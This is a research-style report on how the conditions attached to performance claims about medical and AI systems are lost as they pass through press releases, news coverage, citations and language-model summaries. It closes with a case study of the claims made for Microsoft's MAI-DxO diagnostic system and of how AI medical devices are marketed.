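The original stories about laboratory and animal research averaged 7.5, compared with 5.8 for the rewritten ones. The averages were 7.6 and 5.8 for stories about early trials, and 7.2 and 4.9 for stories about later trials. These differences are large, and because assignment was random, the changes to the stories very likely caused them.

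It is less clear which changes were responsible. The researchers removed exaggerated language and added cautions, such as a warning that no one in the study had gone without the treatment. The results therefore show the effect of replacing a very misleading story with a careful one, which may be larger than the effect of restoring one missing caveat. The participants were also unusual, since the researchers invited more than 80,000 people to get 900 responses, and over 80% of those who took part were women. They answered questions about hypothetical drug names and did not have to make a medical decision.

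Readers were still optimistic about treatments when the stories were carefully worded. The rewritten stories about laboratory and animal research included a standard caution that less than 1% of drugs tested at this stage are approved for patients, yet readers rated these treatments 5.8 out of 10. That was slightly higher than the rating for treatments in the rewritten stories about late-stage trials, but the two groups of stories covered different drugs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

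In *The hype effect*, the nearest experiment on AI news, 622 people in the United States watched videos about self-driving cars or finance with varying amounts of hype. The hype had little direct effect on how credible viewers found scientists, but the researchers did not measure whether it changed what viewers believed the technology could do.

### News about AI

Studies of AI coverage have mostly measured its tone and sources. Tone is a poor guide to whether an article keeps the conditions attached to a claim, since even a gloomy article can quote an accuracy figure without saying what the system was tested on. Kapoor and Narayanan's list of eighteen recurring faults, compiled at Princeton, is more relevant. It includes performance figures without conditions, limitations placed where few people will read them, and wording copied from companies.

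The CNN story on AI diagnosis quoted an expert who thought the real news was the poor standard of testing in the field, but the quotation came near the end. A New York Times article on AI in schools cited a study as evidence that machine learning systems can help students more than human tutors do, but the study never mentions machine learning. The same article said that a grading product could "read students' handwriting", a phrase from the company's publicity. Kapoor and Narayanan chose these examples to illustrate the faults, so they don't show how common each fault is.

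*Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Very few used grandiose language, and 53% mentioned shortcomings of AI. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46% of the articles and less prominent in 37%.

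Articles emphasized benefits much more often when they quoted people with a stake in the product, such as its developers or sellers. Benefits dominated 71% of articles that quoted only these people, 46% of those that also quoted others, and 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Some of this difference probably comes from the subject, because a journalist covering a product launch will call the company, while one investigating a failure may look elsewhere. Journalists can also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only interested parties, costs dominated 38% in The New York Times and 7% in The Wall Street Journal.

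Quoting outside experts seems to help in health news too. Bossema and colleagues found that the odds of an exaggerated causal claim were 2.6 times higher in stories without a new quotation from an independent expert. Only about 7% of stories had such a quotation. A journalist with time to call an expert may also have had time to read the paper, so the difference may come more from careful reporting than from the quotation itself.

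Vicsek and colleagues' own study is a small example of claims changing on the way to the news. Corvinus University of Budapest headlined its press release *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology* (2026). The researchers argue that the media affects AI's future, but they measured only the content of articles and could not compare the media's influence with the technology's. The release also names The New York Times as the most critical paper. In the study it was The Washington Post, where costs dominated half of the articles, compared with 43% in The New York Times. The technology site theGeek repeated both claims, softening the headline only to "almost as much as".

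Other studies disagree about how positive AI news is. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social implications* found that stories about medical AI were mostly positive, more so than AI coverage in general. *The AI doctor will see you now* analyzed 171 newspaper articles from 2015 to 2019 and found that 49 presented AI as outperforming doctors. The count does not show how many of those 49 specified the doctors and the task being compared. In the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, Magalhães and Smit examine American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023 and dispute the idea that journalists systematically hyped AI. They argue that the newspapers instead treated AI's spread as inevitable but left open what it would lead to.

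The detailed evidence on what releases and news change is mainly about health, and most of the releases studied date from 2009 to 2015. Press offices have changed since then. According to Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*, researchers using a detection program estimated that AI wrote nearly a quarter of corporate releases in 2024. The estimate does not cover whether these releases drop more conditions than those written by people.

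The health findings are hard to apply to AI, mainly because many AI stories do not start with a paper. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 Reuters Institute study in which nearly 60% of British news articles about AI concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study covered eight months of reporting in six outlets, according to the European Journalism Observatory's *How News About AI Is Really Just Marketing For The Tech Industry*. That headline greatly overstates the 60% finding.

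When a company announces a result without an independent paper, researchers have no separate source to check news stories against. They can compare a story with the company's technical report, if there is one, but the company also wrote that report and chose which tests to include. A story that faithfully repeated Workado's inflated accuracy claim would have passed such a check.

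## Why does retelling remove conditions?

Even if everyone who retells a performance claim is honest and fairly careful, small losses add up. Suppose each retelling keeps a given condition with probability 0.8. The condition then has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of surviving four retellings. If the claim has three conditions and their losses are independent, the chance that all three survive is about 7% (0.41³). After a single retelling, such as a summary made directly from the paper, that chance is 51%.

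The 7% illustrates how losses accumulate and is not an estimate for real claims, where losses are not independent. Researchers often put their limitations in one paragraph, and an editor who cuts it removes them all at once. If the three conditions always stayed or went together, all three would survive 41% of the time, and otherwise none would. Some conditions are also more likely to survive than others. Press releases studied by Yavchitz and colleagues, for example, always gave the trial's design but rarely mentioned a limitation. Suppose half of the conditions always survive and the rest have a 0.6 chance at each step. The first retelling still keeps 80% on average, but 56% remain after the fourth rather than 41%, because the conditions that are easily lost disappear early. A journalist can also go back to the paper and restore what the release left out.

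### What people remember to pass on

People who retell a text usually shorten it as well as reword it, and either change could remove a condition. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) separated the two effects in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*. They took the abstracts of 16 papers from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long. Some online workers formed chains. The first worker cut the abstract to 1,000 characters, the next cut that summary to 500, and so on down to 64 characters, or about ten words. Other workers cut the original abstract directly to each of these lengths. Both groups wrote summaries of the same lengths, so any difference between them came from the chain.

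Summaries from chains got the conclusion right about 25 percentage points less often than other summaries of the same length. Accuracy fell more for the conclusion than for details such as who took part. This may be because a medical conclusion often includes a condition. One of the abstracts linked coffee drinking to lower mortality in non-smokers, and a worker who dropped "in non-smokers" would have changed the conclusion.

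When an early summary in a chain was good, the later ones were less distorted than summaries made directly from the abstract, because someone had already picked out what mattered. Summaries that reused the abstract's key phrases also kept its meaning better than those that paraphrased it. People might therefore be more likely to keep a condition when they work from a good press release than from a long paper.

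In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) compared how well a claim and information about its reliability survive retelling, in experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some participants heard a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on. The researchers varied whether the forecast was for a rise or a fall and how reliable it seemed, for example by changing the speaker's confidence and credentials. Other participants heard either the original or a retelling.

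Among people who heard the originals, the reliable versions scored 1.18 standard deviations higher for reliability than the unreliable ones. Among people who heard a retelling, the difference was 0.12, so a single retelling removed about 90% of it. Retelling removed only about a third of the corresponding difference for the forecast itself.

Participants could recall the forecast's reliability when asked, but it often didn't come to mind while they were speaking. When a note on the recording screen reminded them to pass on both the forecast and its reliability, reliability was no longer lost more than the forecast. Lack of space doesn't explain the omissions, because the longest tenth of the retellings were about as long as the originals, and fewer than 30% of them mentioned reliability. Participants also rated reliability as no less important than the forecast, and most expected it to be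 easier to convey.

Graeber and colleagues suggest that people are out of practice at conveying reliability because listeners rarely ask about it. In a large collection of everyday British conversations, people requesting information almost never asked explicitly how reliable it was. Phrases such as "maybe" and "I'm quite sure" are also similar, which may make a particular one hard to retrieve. A condition such as "in mice" is more distinctive than "maybe", so conditions may be passed on more often than reliability was in the experiment. Still, the experiment shows that people can leave out a caveat they remember and consider important, even when they would earn money by conveying it.

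### Writing for different readers

Forgetting explains less of the loss among professional writers, who have time to check what they have left out. In *Accommodating Science*, Fahnestock (1986) argued that their purpose changes with their audience. She compared papers in the journal *Science* with short accounts of the same research in popular magazines, several of them from the journal's own publisher.

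One paper described a tropical bee that feeds on dead animals. It reported that the bees "appear to" break down flesh with a secretion and that their behaviour suggested they passed food to nestmates. The magazine stated both as facts. It also called the bee the only species that cannot carry pollen, although the researcher had not claimed that all other bees can. A paper on the cheetah's low genetic variation listed other wild animals with low variation, such as the moose and the polar bear. The magazine left them out and said that such uniformity usually occurs only in specially bred laboratory mice.

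The changes were more serious in coverage of a 1980 paper by Benbow and Stanley on sex differences in mathematics. They wrote that they favoured the hypothesis of superior male ability but that their data were consistent with many alternatives. *Newsweek* accurately quoted the hypothesis from the middle of the sentence but left out the words that made it a hypothesis. The magazine also reported that more than half the boys in one group of eighth-graders scored above 600, while none of the girls did. The group had only 22 pupils, and the researchers had explicitly excluded it when they gave their most extreme results.

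Fahnestock argues that a scientific paper tries to show that a finding is true, while a popular account celebrates the finding, either as a wonder or for its uses. Caution makes the paper more convincing because expert readers may attack any overstatement. In a magazine, the same caution makes it less clear why the finding deserves attention. Fahnestock also draws on classical rhetoric, which holds that public arguments first address whether something happened, then its cause, its value and what to do about it. General readers want the later questions answered, and a writer can get to those questions only by treating the first as settled.

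She chose her examples to illustrate the argument, so they don't show how often such changes occur. Journalists weren't responsible for all of the changes, since researchers sometimes made bolder claims in interviews than in their papers. For instance, an article on hibernating bears included the lead researcher's assertion that bears turn a waste product into protein, a claim that was not in the paper.

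Fahnestock described these changes using a scale from the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, whose book *Laboratory Life* (1979) examines how scientific statements become facts. The scale has five types of statement, illustrated here with invented examples about a program that reads scans.

| Type | Form of the statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open speculation | It is tempting to think the program could find tumours that doctors miss. |
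| 2 | A claim with its doubts or evidence on show | Some evidence suggests that the program finds tumours that doctors miss. |
| 3 | A claim credited to a source | Lee reported that the program finds tumours that doctors miss. |
| 4 | A plain statement of fact | The program finds tumours that doctors miss. |
| 5 | Something insiders take for granted | Nobody says it unless an outsider asks. |

A claim can deserve to move up the scale, for example when other hospitals test the program and get the same result, but repetition alone doesn't justify the move. The scale measures certainty, while most conditions limit a claim's scope. "The program found 94% of tumours in scans from one hospital" is a plain statement of fact, which is type 4. Cutting "in scans from one hospital" makes the claim much broader but leaves it at type 4.

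### How citations turn a claim into a fact

Scientists can harden a claim in the same way when they cite one another. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the belief that β amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and damages the muscles of people with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. He collected 242 papers that discussed the belief and the 675 citations that supported their statements about it.

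Four influential papers from one laboratory supported the belief with data, and six papers contained data that weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these data. Review articles with no data of their own then increased the imbalance, and 95% of all citation chains in the network ran through four reviews by one research group.

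Some citations changed the claim itself. One paper proposed that the protein deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it for the claim that the deposits come first, although no new experiment had been done in between. Another paper found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation.

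A retelling of Greenberg's own study also changed a condition. The Scholarly Kitchen reported that the belief he studied was about muscle damage in Alzheimer's patients, but the patients had inclusion body myositis.

Greenberg studied only one belief, so his results can't show whether claims usually harden. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) applied his method to two statistics: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops, and that it takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Among 3,693 documents, they found that 60% to 80% of citation paths ended in a source that had no supporting data or did not contain the number. On the available data, the true shares could be from 18% to 50% for crops and from 45% to 90% for water.

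In 9% of the paths, an uncertain claim became a definite one. For example, "40–45%" became "40%". But in about 8%, a definite claim became uncertain, so retelling does not always make a claim more definite. An added qualifier may not restore one that was lost, since a writer can put "about" before a number without knowing how uncertain it is.

Some authors kept the number but changed what it measured. They reported 70% of water *withdrawals* as 70% of water *consumption*, which excludes withdrawn water that flows back into rivers. The University of Chicago made a similar substitution in its press release on crime forecasts. Checking that the number matches the source would catch neither mistake.

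### Sentences with no stated scope

"AI diagnoses cancer" contains no hedge and no number to check. Linguists call such a sentence a generic, meaning that it describes a whole category without specifying how many members it covers. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* points out that one boy who doesn't play with trucks disproves "All boys play with trucks" but not "Boys play with trucks". Similarly, a program that misses most tumours does not clearly refute "AI diagnoses cancer". The writer can mean that some systems diagnose some cancers in some tests, while the reader takes it as a statement about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor found conclusions about AI as a class in about half of abstracts, and a generic is the easiest way to phrase such a conclusion.

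Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, measured how broadly people read such sentences. They showed 432 people conclusions from psychology and medicine in three forms: generic ("statins reduce..."), past tense ("statins reduced...") and hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated each conclusion's scope on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to everyone. Generics scored 0.36 points higher than past-tense versions and 0.30 higher than hedged ones.

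Laypeople read the generics about 0.3 points more broadly than psychologists did and about 0.5 points more broadly than biomedical researchers did. Psychologists also distinguished much more sharply between the generic and past-tense versions than laypeople did. To a psychologist, "the program detected cancers" may imply "in our sample", but a lay reader is less likely to notice that limit. A researcher could therefore write a sentence that seems properly limited and still mislead the public.

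The same experiment tested two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Both rated the generic conclusions as even more widely applicable than laypeople did. When asked which wording would best report a typical result, only 6% of people chose the bare generic, while ChatGPT-5 chose it in 52% of its responses. Most people preferred "the study suggests", and DeepSeek usually did too.

### When a language model writes the summary

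A preference in a survey may not carry over to actual summaries, but there is direct evidence on those too. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examines 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles.

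The researchers looked for three kinds of broadening: a generic claim in place of one about a specific or quantified group, the present tense in place of the past, and a recommendation in place of a description. A text counted as generalised if at least one of its claims about results took one of these broad forms. A model's overgeneralisation rate was the share of summaries that were generalised minus the share of originals that were. Across models and prompts, the rate ranged from −1% for Claude 2 to 73% for LLaMA 3.3 70B. It can be negative because a summary can also be narrower than its source.

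The researchers tested three prompts: a simple request for a summary, a request to work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. Most models generalised more often when given the accuracy prompt. Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 were generalised. The table gives the number of generalised summaries for the models that received both the simple prompt and the accuracy prompt.

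| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Overall, asking for accuracy multiplied the odds of a generalised summary by 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that the prompt produced longer summaries, which have more chances to include a broad claim. One such claim is enough for a summary to count as generalised.

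Other experiments suggest that instructions can help. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a rerun of a study in which 15 model-driven agents passed on a rumour. The original researchers had told the agents to be accurate, and when the new team removed that instruction, the text drifted from the first message faster. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that models distorted texts more as chains of translations grew longer and more complex. More restrictive prompts reduced the distortion, as did a lower temperature, which makes a model's output less random. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that a temperature of zero cut the odds of a generalised summary by 76% compared with a temperature of 0.7.

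The results on accuracy prompts may not conflict, because the experiments measured different things. The rumour study scored how similar each message was in meaning to the original, so a long message could lose "in mice" and still score well. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tracked properties such as positivity and length, and found that small biases in a single output can build up along a chain. Neither study counted how many conditions survived.

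Peters and Chin-Yee's measure has the opposite weakness, since it counts changes that hardly matter. In one of their examples, an abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and the summary said it "is associated". Another example involved a larger change. The abstract reported that certain weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. It left out the dose, the comparator and the length of the trial, any of which could be a material condition for a doctor.

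In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that an abstract is too narrow a standard for judging a summary, because abstracts are unusually cautious and readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means. Researchers generalise more freely in their discussion sections, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were justified. The objection is right about many changes of tense, and it means the 73% is not a rate of false statements.

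That argument is weaker against the comparison with human summaries. *NEJM Journal Watch* pays experts to tell doctors what new research found, and their summaries of the 100 full articles were not significantly more generalised than the articles themselves. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the summaries by ChatGPT and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Useful summaries of medical research evidently don't need to be so broad, although a university press office might have generalised as much as the chatbots did.

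All ten models are now old. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. One paper and two models are too few to show that the problem has gone away. The experiment in which ChatGPT-5 favoured generics suggests that it persists, but that experiment measured ratings and stated preferences, not summaries. Until someone repeats the full study on models from 2026, the published rates are best treated as a record of what chatbots did up to early 2025.

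### Who benefits from a broader claim

Most people who retell a performance claim have a reason to make it sound impressive. Researchers want reviewers to notice their papers, press offices want coverage, journalists want readers and companies want customers. Leaving out "on academic writing" made Workado's detector appeal to a much larger market.

Describing these incentives is easier than measuring their effect. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "novel" and "robust", appeared in the abstracts of 17 million papers. Their use rose steadily from 2000 and faster after 2023. The researchers suggest that authors are competing for reviewers' limited attention. The recent acceleration could have a different cause, since it coincided with signs that authors were using AI to write.

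Incentives can also shape what people regard as good communication. In *LLMs as Science Journalists*, Alshomary, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to interview researchers about their work, using about 18,000 press releases as examples of effective communication. An automated judge had selected the releases for accessible language, social impact and scientific context. Context may include the strength of the evidence, but none of the criteria covered whether a release kept the study's limits, so a release that dropped every condition could have qualified as a good example.

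### Different causes, different remedies

If people drop conditions because they forget them, retelling should make weak claims look stronger and strong claims look weaker. Graeber and colleagues found this pattern, with listeners trusting unreliable forecasts more and reliable ones less after a retelling. If people instead drop conditions because they benefit from doing so, the changes should mostly make the result look better. The abstracts in Dhiman and colleagues' review of cancer studies fit this second explanation better, since they usually left out the advice to test a model elsewhere but kept the advice to use it.

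Both causes are probably at work, but in different people. A reminder removed the gap in Graeber and colleagues' experiment, where participants had no reason to favour one forecast over another. It might also help a civil servant summarising a report or a journalist on a deadline. It would have much less effect on a marketing department that knows about the condition and would rather not mention it. Changing that behaviour requires a consequence for leaving the condition out, such as a regulator's penalty or a journal's refusal to publish.

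Fahnestock's account implies that even a well-meaning writer will cut a separate paragraph of limitations because it interrupts the story. A condition is more likely to survive if it is part of the story, as in "the program worked in one hospital, and nobody has tried it in another". This wording also avoids a generic claim and states the limit outright instead of relying on the past tense, which lay readers tend to miss.

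When repeated citation has made a claim sound more certain than it originally was, readers can check it against the original data. *Micropublications* proposes a format that links each scientific claim to its supporting data and methods, so that readers can see when a chain of citations leads to no supporting data. But these links could not recover a condition that the researchers never recorded, such as a language model's reasoning setting.

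Asking a chatbot to be accurate is a poor safeguard against losing conditions. Telling it what the summary must keep may work better, such as the system's version, the people or cases it was tested on, and what it was compared with. The on-screen reminder that worked on people was specific in this way, but the approach is untested on current models.

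## What happens to test conditions between a medical AI study and its use in hospitals?

On 30 June 2025 Microsoft announced that its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) had solved 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 doctors had averaged 20%. This claim is easier to trace than most because Microsoft published a paper and a company post, journalists and doctors responded, and in October 2026 the company published a second test with two of the original conditions changed. The second test shows roughly how much those conditions had affected the results.

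### How Microsoft ran the test

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 records of puzzling patients, published with their final diagnoses in a medical journal, into an interactive exercise. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. One language model holds the complete case file and answers the requests, making up plausible results for tests missing from the published record. Another compares the diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same treatment. The paper's AI system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading theory while another objects to expensive tests.

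Of the 21 doctors, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because the answers are published online. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the AI was compared with generalists working from memory. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that in practice such doctors could look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist.

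The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, whereas the AI scores cover all 304. This probably didn't favour the AI systems, which tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. A more serious limit is that every patient in the set was ill, so the test could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone healthy. The underlying model, OpenAI's o3, scored 78.6% with a minimal prompt, so most of the lead over the doctors came from o3 rather than from the panel of five.

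The judge was also o3, so it might have favoured o3's answers. To check, Microsoft's own physicians marked 56 of the best system's diagnoses and 56 human ones. They disagreed with the judge on five of the 112, and in four of those they thought its marking was too strict, so marking errors can't explain the gap of 65 percentage points.

### Which conditions survived the retelling

The paper's abstract describes the cases as "diagnostically challenging" and the doctors as generalists, but it already omits the condition that the doctors worked without references.

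*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), King and Nori's post for the company, opens with a score "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". The post does state the two main limits, that the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI and that the system still needed testing on everyday illnesses, but only late, under the heading "What's Next?". It calls the doctors "experts" and never says that they were generalists. Readers who knew that most of them worked in primary care would have been less surprised by the doctors' 20% score, since the post also explains that such cases often require several specialists.

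King and Nori mentioned the difficulty of the cases early in their post, where it makes the score more impressive, and again near the end as a limit, because success on rare diseases doesn't establish success on common ones. The first point is much easier to repeat. Mikhail's (2025) Fortune story, *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases four times...*, kept "complex" in the headline but left that limit until the closing paragraphs. She also wrote that Microsoft's system "is trained using" the US medical licensing exam, which King and Nori had mentioned only as an older way of testing AI.

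ICT&health's headline, *New medical AI tool four times more accurate than doctors*, included no test conditions. Other trade journalists reported more of them. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* explained beside the scores that the doctors were all generalists and could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Medical Economics (2025) also reported both limits. Anyone who read the post to the end could have found them.

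Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who co-wrote the paper, went further than most of the journalists. In an interview with Kantrowitz, *Inside Microsoft's AI That Diagnoses Better Than Doctors*, he called the participants "expert physicians" and described "a 4x improvement on human performance across the board". He acknowledged that his team had not tried the system on everyday complaints, but predicted that it would "almost certainly" do better on them because they are more common in training data. In the paper, he and his colleagues had said they did not know whether the gains would carry over to common illnesses. The table shows which of three test conditions each account included.

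| Account | Cases were unusually hard | Doctors were generalists | Doctors had no references or colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's abstract | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paper's full text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft's post | Yes | No | Near the end |
| Mikhail's headline | Yes | No | No |
| Mikhail's article | Yes | No | Near the end |
| Kantrowitz's introduction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suleyman's answers | Yes | No | No |

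The doctors' lack of specialist training was the easiest condition to lose, although it takes one word to state. After the company's post left it out, a journalist could find it only in the paper.

The claim about cost lost a different condition, which was the setup it applied to. King and Nori reported the 85.5% and then wrote that MAI-DxO had achieved both higher accuracy and lower testing costs than the doctors. According to the paper, the setup that scored 85.5% ordered tests worth an estimated $7,184 per case, more than twice the doctors' $2,963. A cheaper setup scored 79.9% and ordered tests worth $2,396, about a fifth less than the doctors. The full headline of TechRepublic's *Microsoft's Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics* continued "85.5% Accuracy, 20% Cheaper Than Doctors", although no setup in the paper achieved both.

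In *AI vs doctors*, a reply on a BMJ blog, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) restored most of the missing conditions: the doctors were generalists without their usual resources, the journal had chosen the cases because they were atypical, and nobody had yet peer-reviewed the study. They also argued that 21 doctors are too few to support broad conclusions about human diagnosis. This objection is weaker than the others, because the 21 doctors made 764 diagnoses and even the best scored only 41%. Recruiting more generalists would probably not have closed the gap, but recruiting specialists or letting the doctors work in teams might have narrowed it considerably.

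### What changed in the second test

Microsoft published its second test in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026. The news site ummid quoted the abstract in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate than doctors* (2026). MAI-DxO, now running on GPT-5, solved 83.2% of the same 304 journal cases. Generalists who could consult reference materials solved 36.1%, and those who could not solved 22%. The researchers added 325 cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of emergency department records. All of these cases came from patients who were later admitted to the hospital. On them, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the generalists 46.8%.

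The system was about 3.8 times as accurate as doctors without references, 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with them, and 1.7 times as accurate on the emergency cases. MAI-DxO's own scores hardly changed, so almost all of the difference came from changes in the doctors' scores. The size of the advantage depended on both the restriction on references and the choice of cases. "Four times better than doctors" holds only for generalists working from memory on some of the hardest cases in medicine. The smaller advantage is still large, and a hospital might reasonably be more interested in a 34-point lead over generalists on emergency cases than in a 65-point lead on medical puzzles.

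EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) pointed out that Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not specialist teams, and that a simulation can't show whether patients would fare better. Patients admitted from an emergency department are also sicker than most people who see a doctor, so the test still provides little evidence about ordinary appointments.

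The abstract gave the doctors' scores when they could use references but left out their lower score without them. Several reporters followed the abstract. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) described the tool as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Revell's headline, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026), kept both the type of doctor and the type of case. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) mentioned the simulation in its headline and called the lack of specialists an "important catch" in its third paragraph.

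Other headlines kept the old claim or broadened it. Ummid's "up to 4 times" comes from the comparison with doctors who had no references, although the article also gives the 36%. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing...* (2026) compared the system with "real doctors" and left out both the simulation and the type of doctor, although the page's description includes them. In South Korea, the subheading of 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* ("Better than a doctor"), put the system's accuracy at 3.7 times that of doctors for both rare diseases and emergencies, but the article itself gives 1.7 times for emergencies.

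The same Korean article reported that Microsoft had begun a clinical study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but EconoTimes described the study as planned, with no start date, and ummid reported that it could begin within the next couple of months. The study will compare MAI-DxO's assessments of real patients with those of physicians, which a simulation cannot do. However, the emergency records in MIMIC-IV-ED come from the same hospital. The study would therefore test the system on patients from a later period but not at a new hospital, and other hospitals would still need their own evidence.

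A test by outsiders suggests that the choice of language model also matters. *GraphDx* (2026) introduces a rival diagnostic system and compares it with Microsoft's method, using exam questions and hospital records from MIMIC-IV. With the model DeepSeek-V3, Microsoft's method improved accuracy on the exam questions but ordered many expensive tests. With the smaller Llama 3.3, its performance collapsed, and on the hospital records its scores were lower and varied widely. GraphDx's developers have a reason to find weaknesses in a competing method, and they used less capable models than GPT-5. Still, their result fits a condition that Nori and colleagues stated in their full text, that the method helps all "sufficiently capable" models. Their abstract omits this condition and lists six model families, including Llama.

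### What companies tell regulators and buyers

MAI-DxO is a research system, but hospitals already use hundreds of AI products. Most of those sold in the United States have 510(k) clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which a company gets by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA publishes a summary of each clearance, so researchers can compare the summary with the company's advertising.

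*Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence...* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared companies' advertising with FDA records for 119 software-heavy devices cleared between November 2021 and March 2022. It rated 96 devices (80.7%) as consistent. Another 15 (12.6%) were discrepant, meaning that the company advertised AI but neither the clearance summary nor the FDA's list of AI devices mentioned it. The remaining eight (6.7%) were contentious because the advertising only hinted at AI with words such as "smart".

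Those percentages understate the problem for a buyer looking at AI products, because the 96 consistent devices include 52 whose makers mentioned AI in neither their marketing nor their clearance documents. Excluding those 52 leaves 67 devices whose marketing mentioned or suggested AI, and 23 of these (34%) had no matching statement in the clearance documents.

Clark and colleagues compared mentions of AI, not performance figures, so a mismatch in their review doesn't mean that a company exaggerated how well its device works. Nor does it prove that the FDA never examined the AI, since a company might have described the software in its summary without using the term. The maker of NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system for measuring blood flow in the brain, advertised its "cutting-edge AI", but its summary mentioned an algorithm and nothing else about AI. A hospital would have to ask the company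 whether that difference in wording reflects a difference in what the FDA reviewed. Clark and colleagues also had trouble obtaining some marketing material because several companies required potential buyers to request a demonstration first.

European rules require a company to state a medical device's intended use, and this statement should tell a hospital when a performance claim applies. In *How AI should be used in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024) checked the statements for 139 AI radiology products for six items drawn from international standards. All the products had a CE mark, which is required for sale in the European Union.

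| Item | Statements that include it (of 139) |
|---|---|
| How the product works | 116 (83%) |
| Part of the body | 115 (83%) |
| Medical indication | 89 (64%) |
| Intended user | 81 (58%) |
| Patient population | 29 (21%) |
| Setting of use | 24 (17%) |

Only seven statements included all six. Companies usually described the product but left out the conditions in which it should work, which a hospital most needs to know. One statement consisted of little more than "artificial intelligence software for prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities". A radiologist can't tell from this whether the product is suitable for children or for an emergency department.

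Disclaimers were more common than some of these basic facts, but they didn't always help. Of the 139 statements, 56 carried disclaimers, and 13 of those contradicted the product's own claim. One company wrote that its chest X-ray tool lists and locates suspected findings, but also that it is not a diagnostic device and should not be used to help decide how to manage the patient. A doctor would presumably use a list of suspected findings for those purposes. Such a disclaimer may limit the company's responsibility, but a hospital can't learn from it how the product performs under particular conditions.

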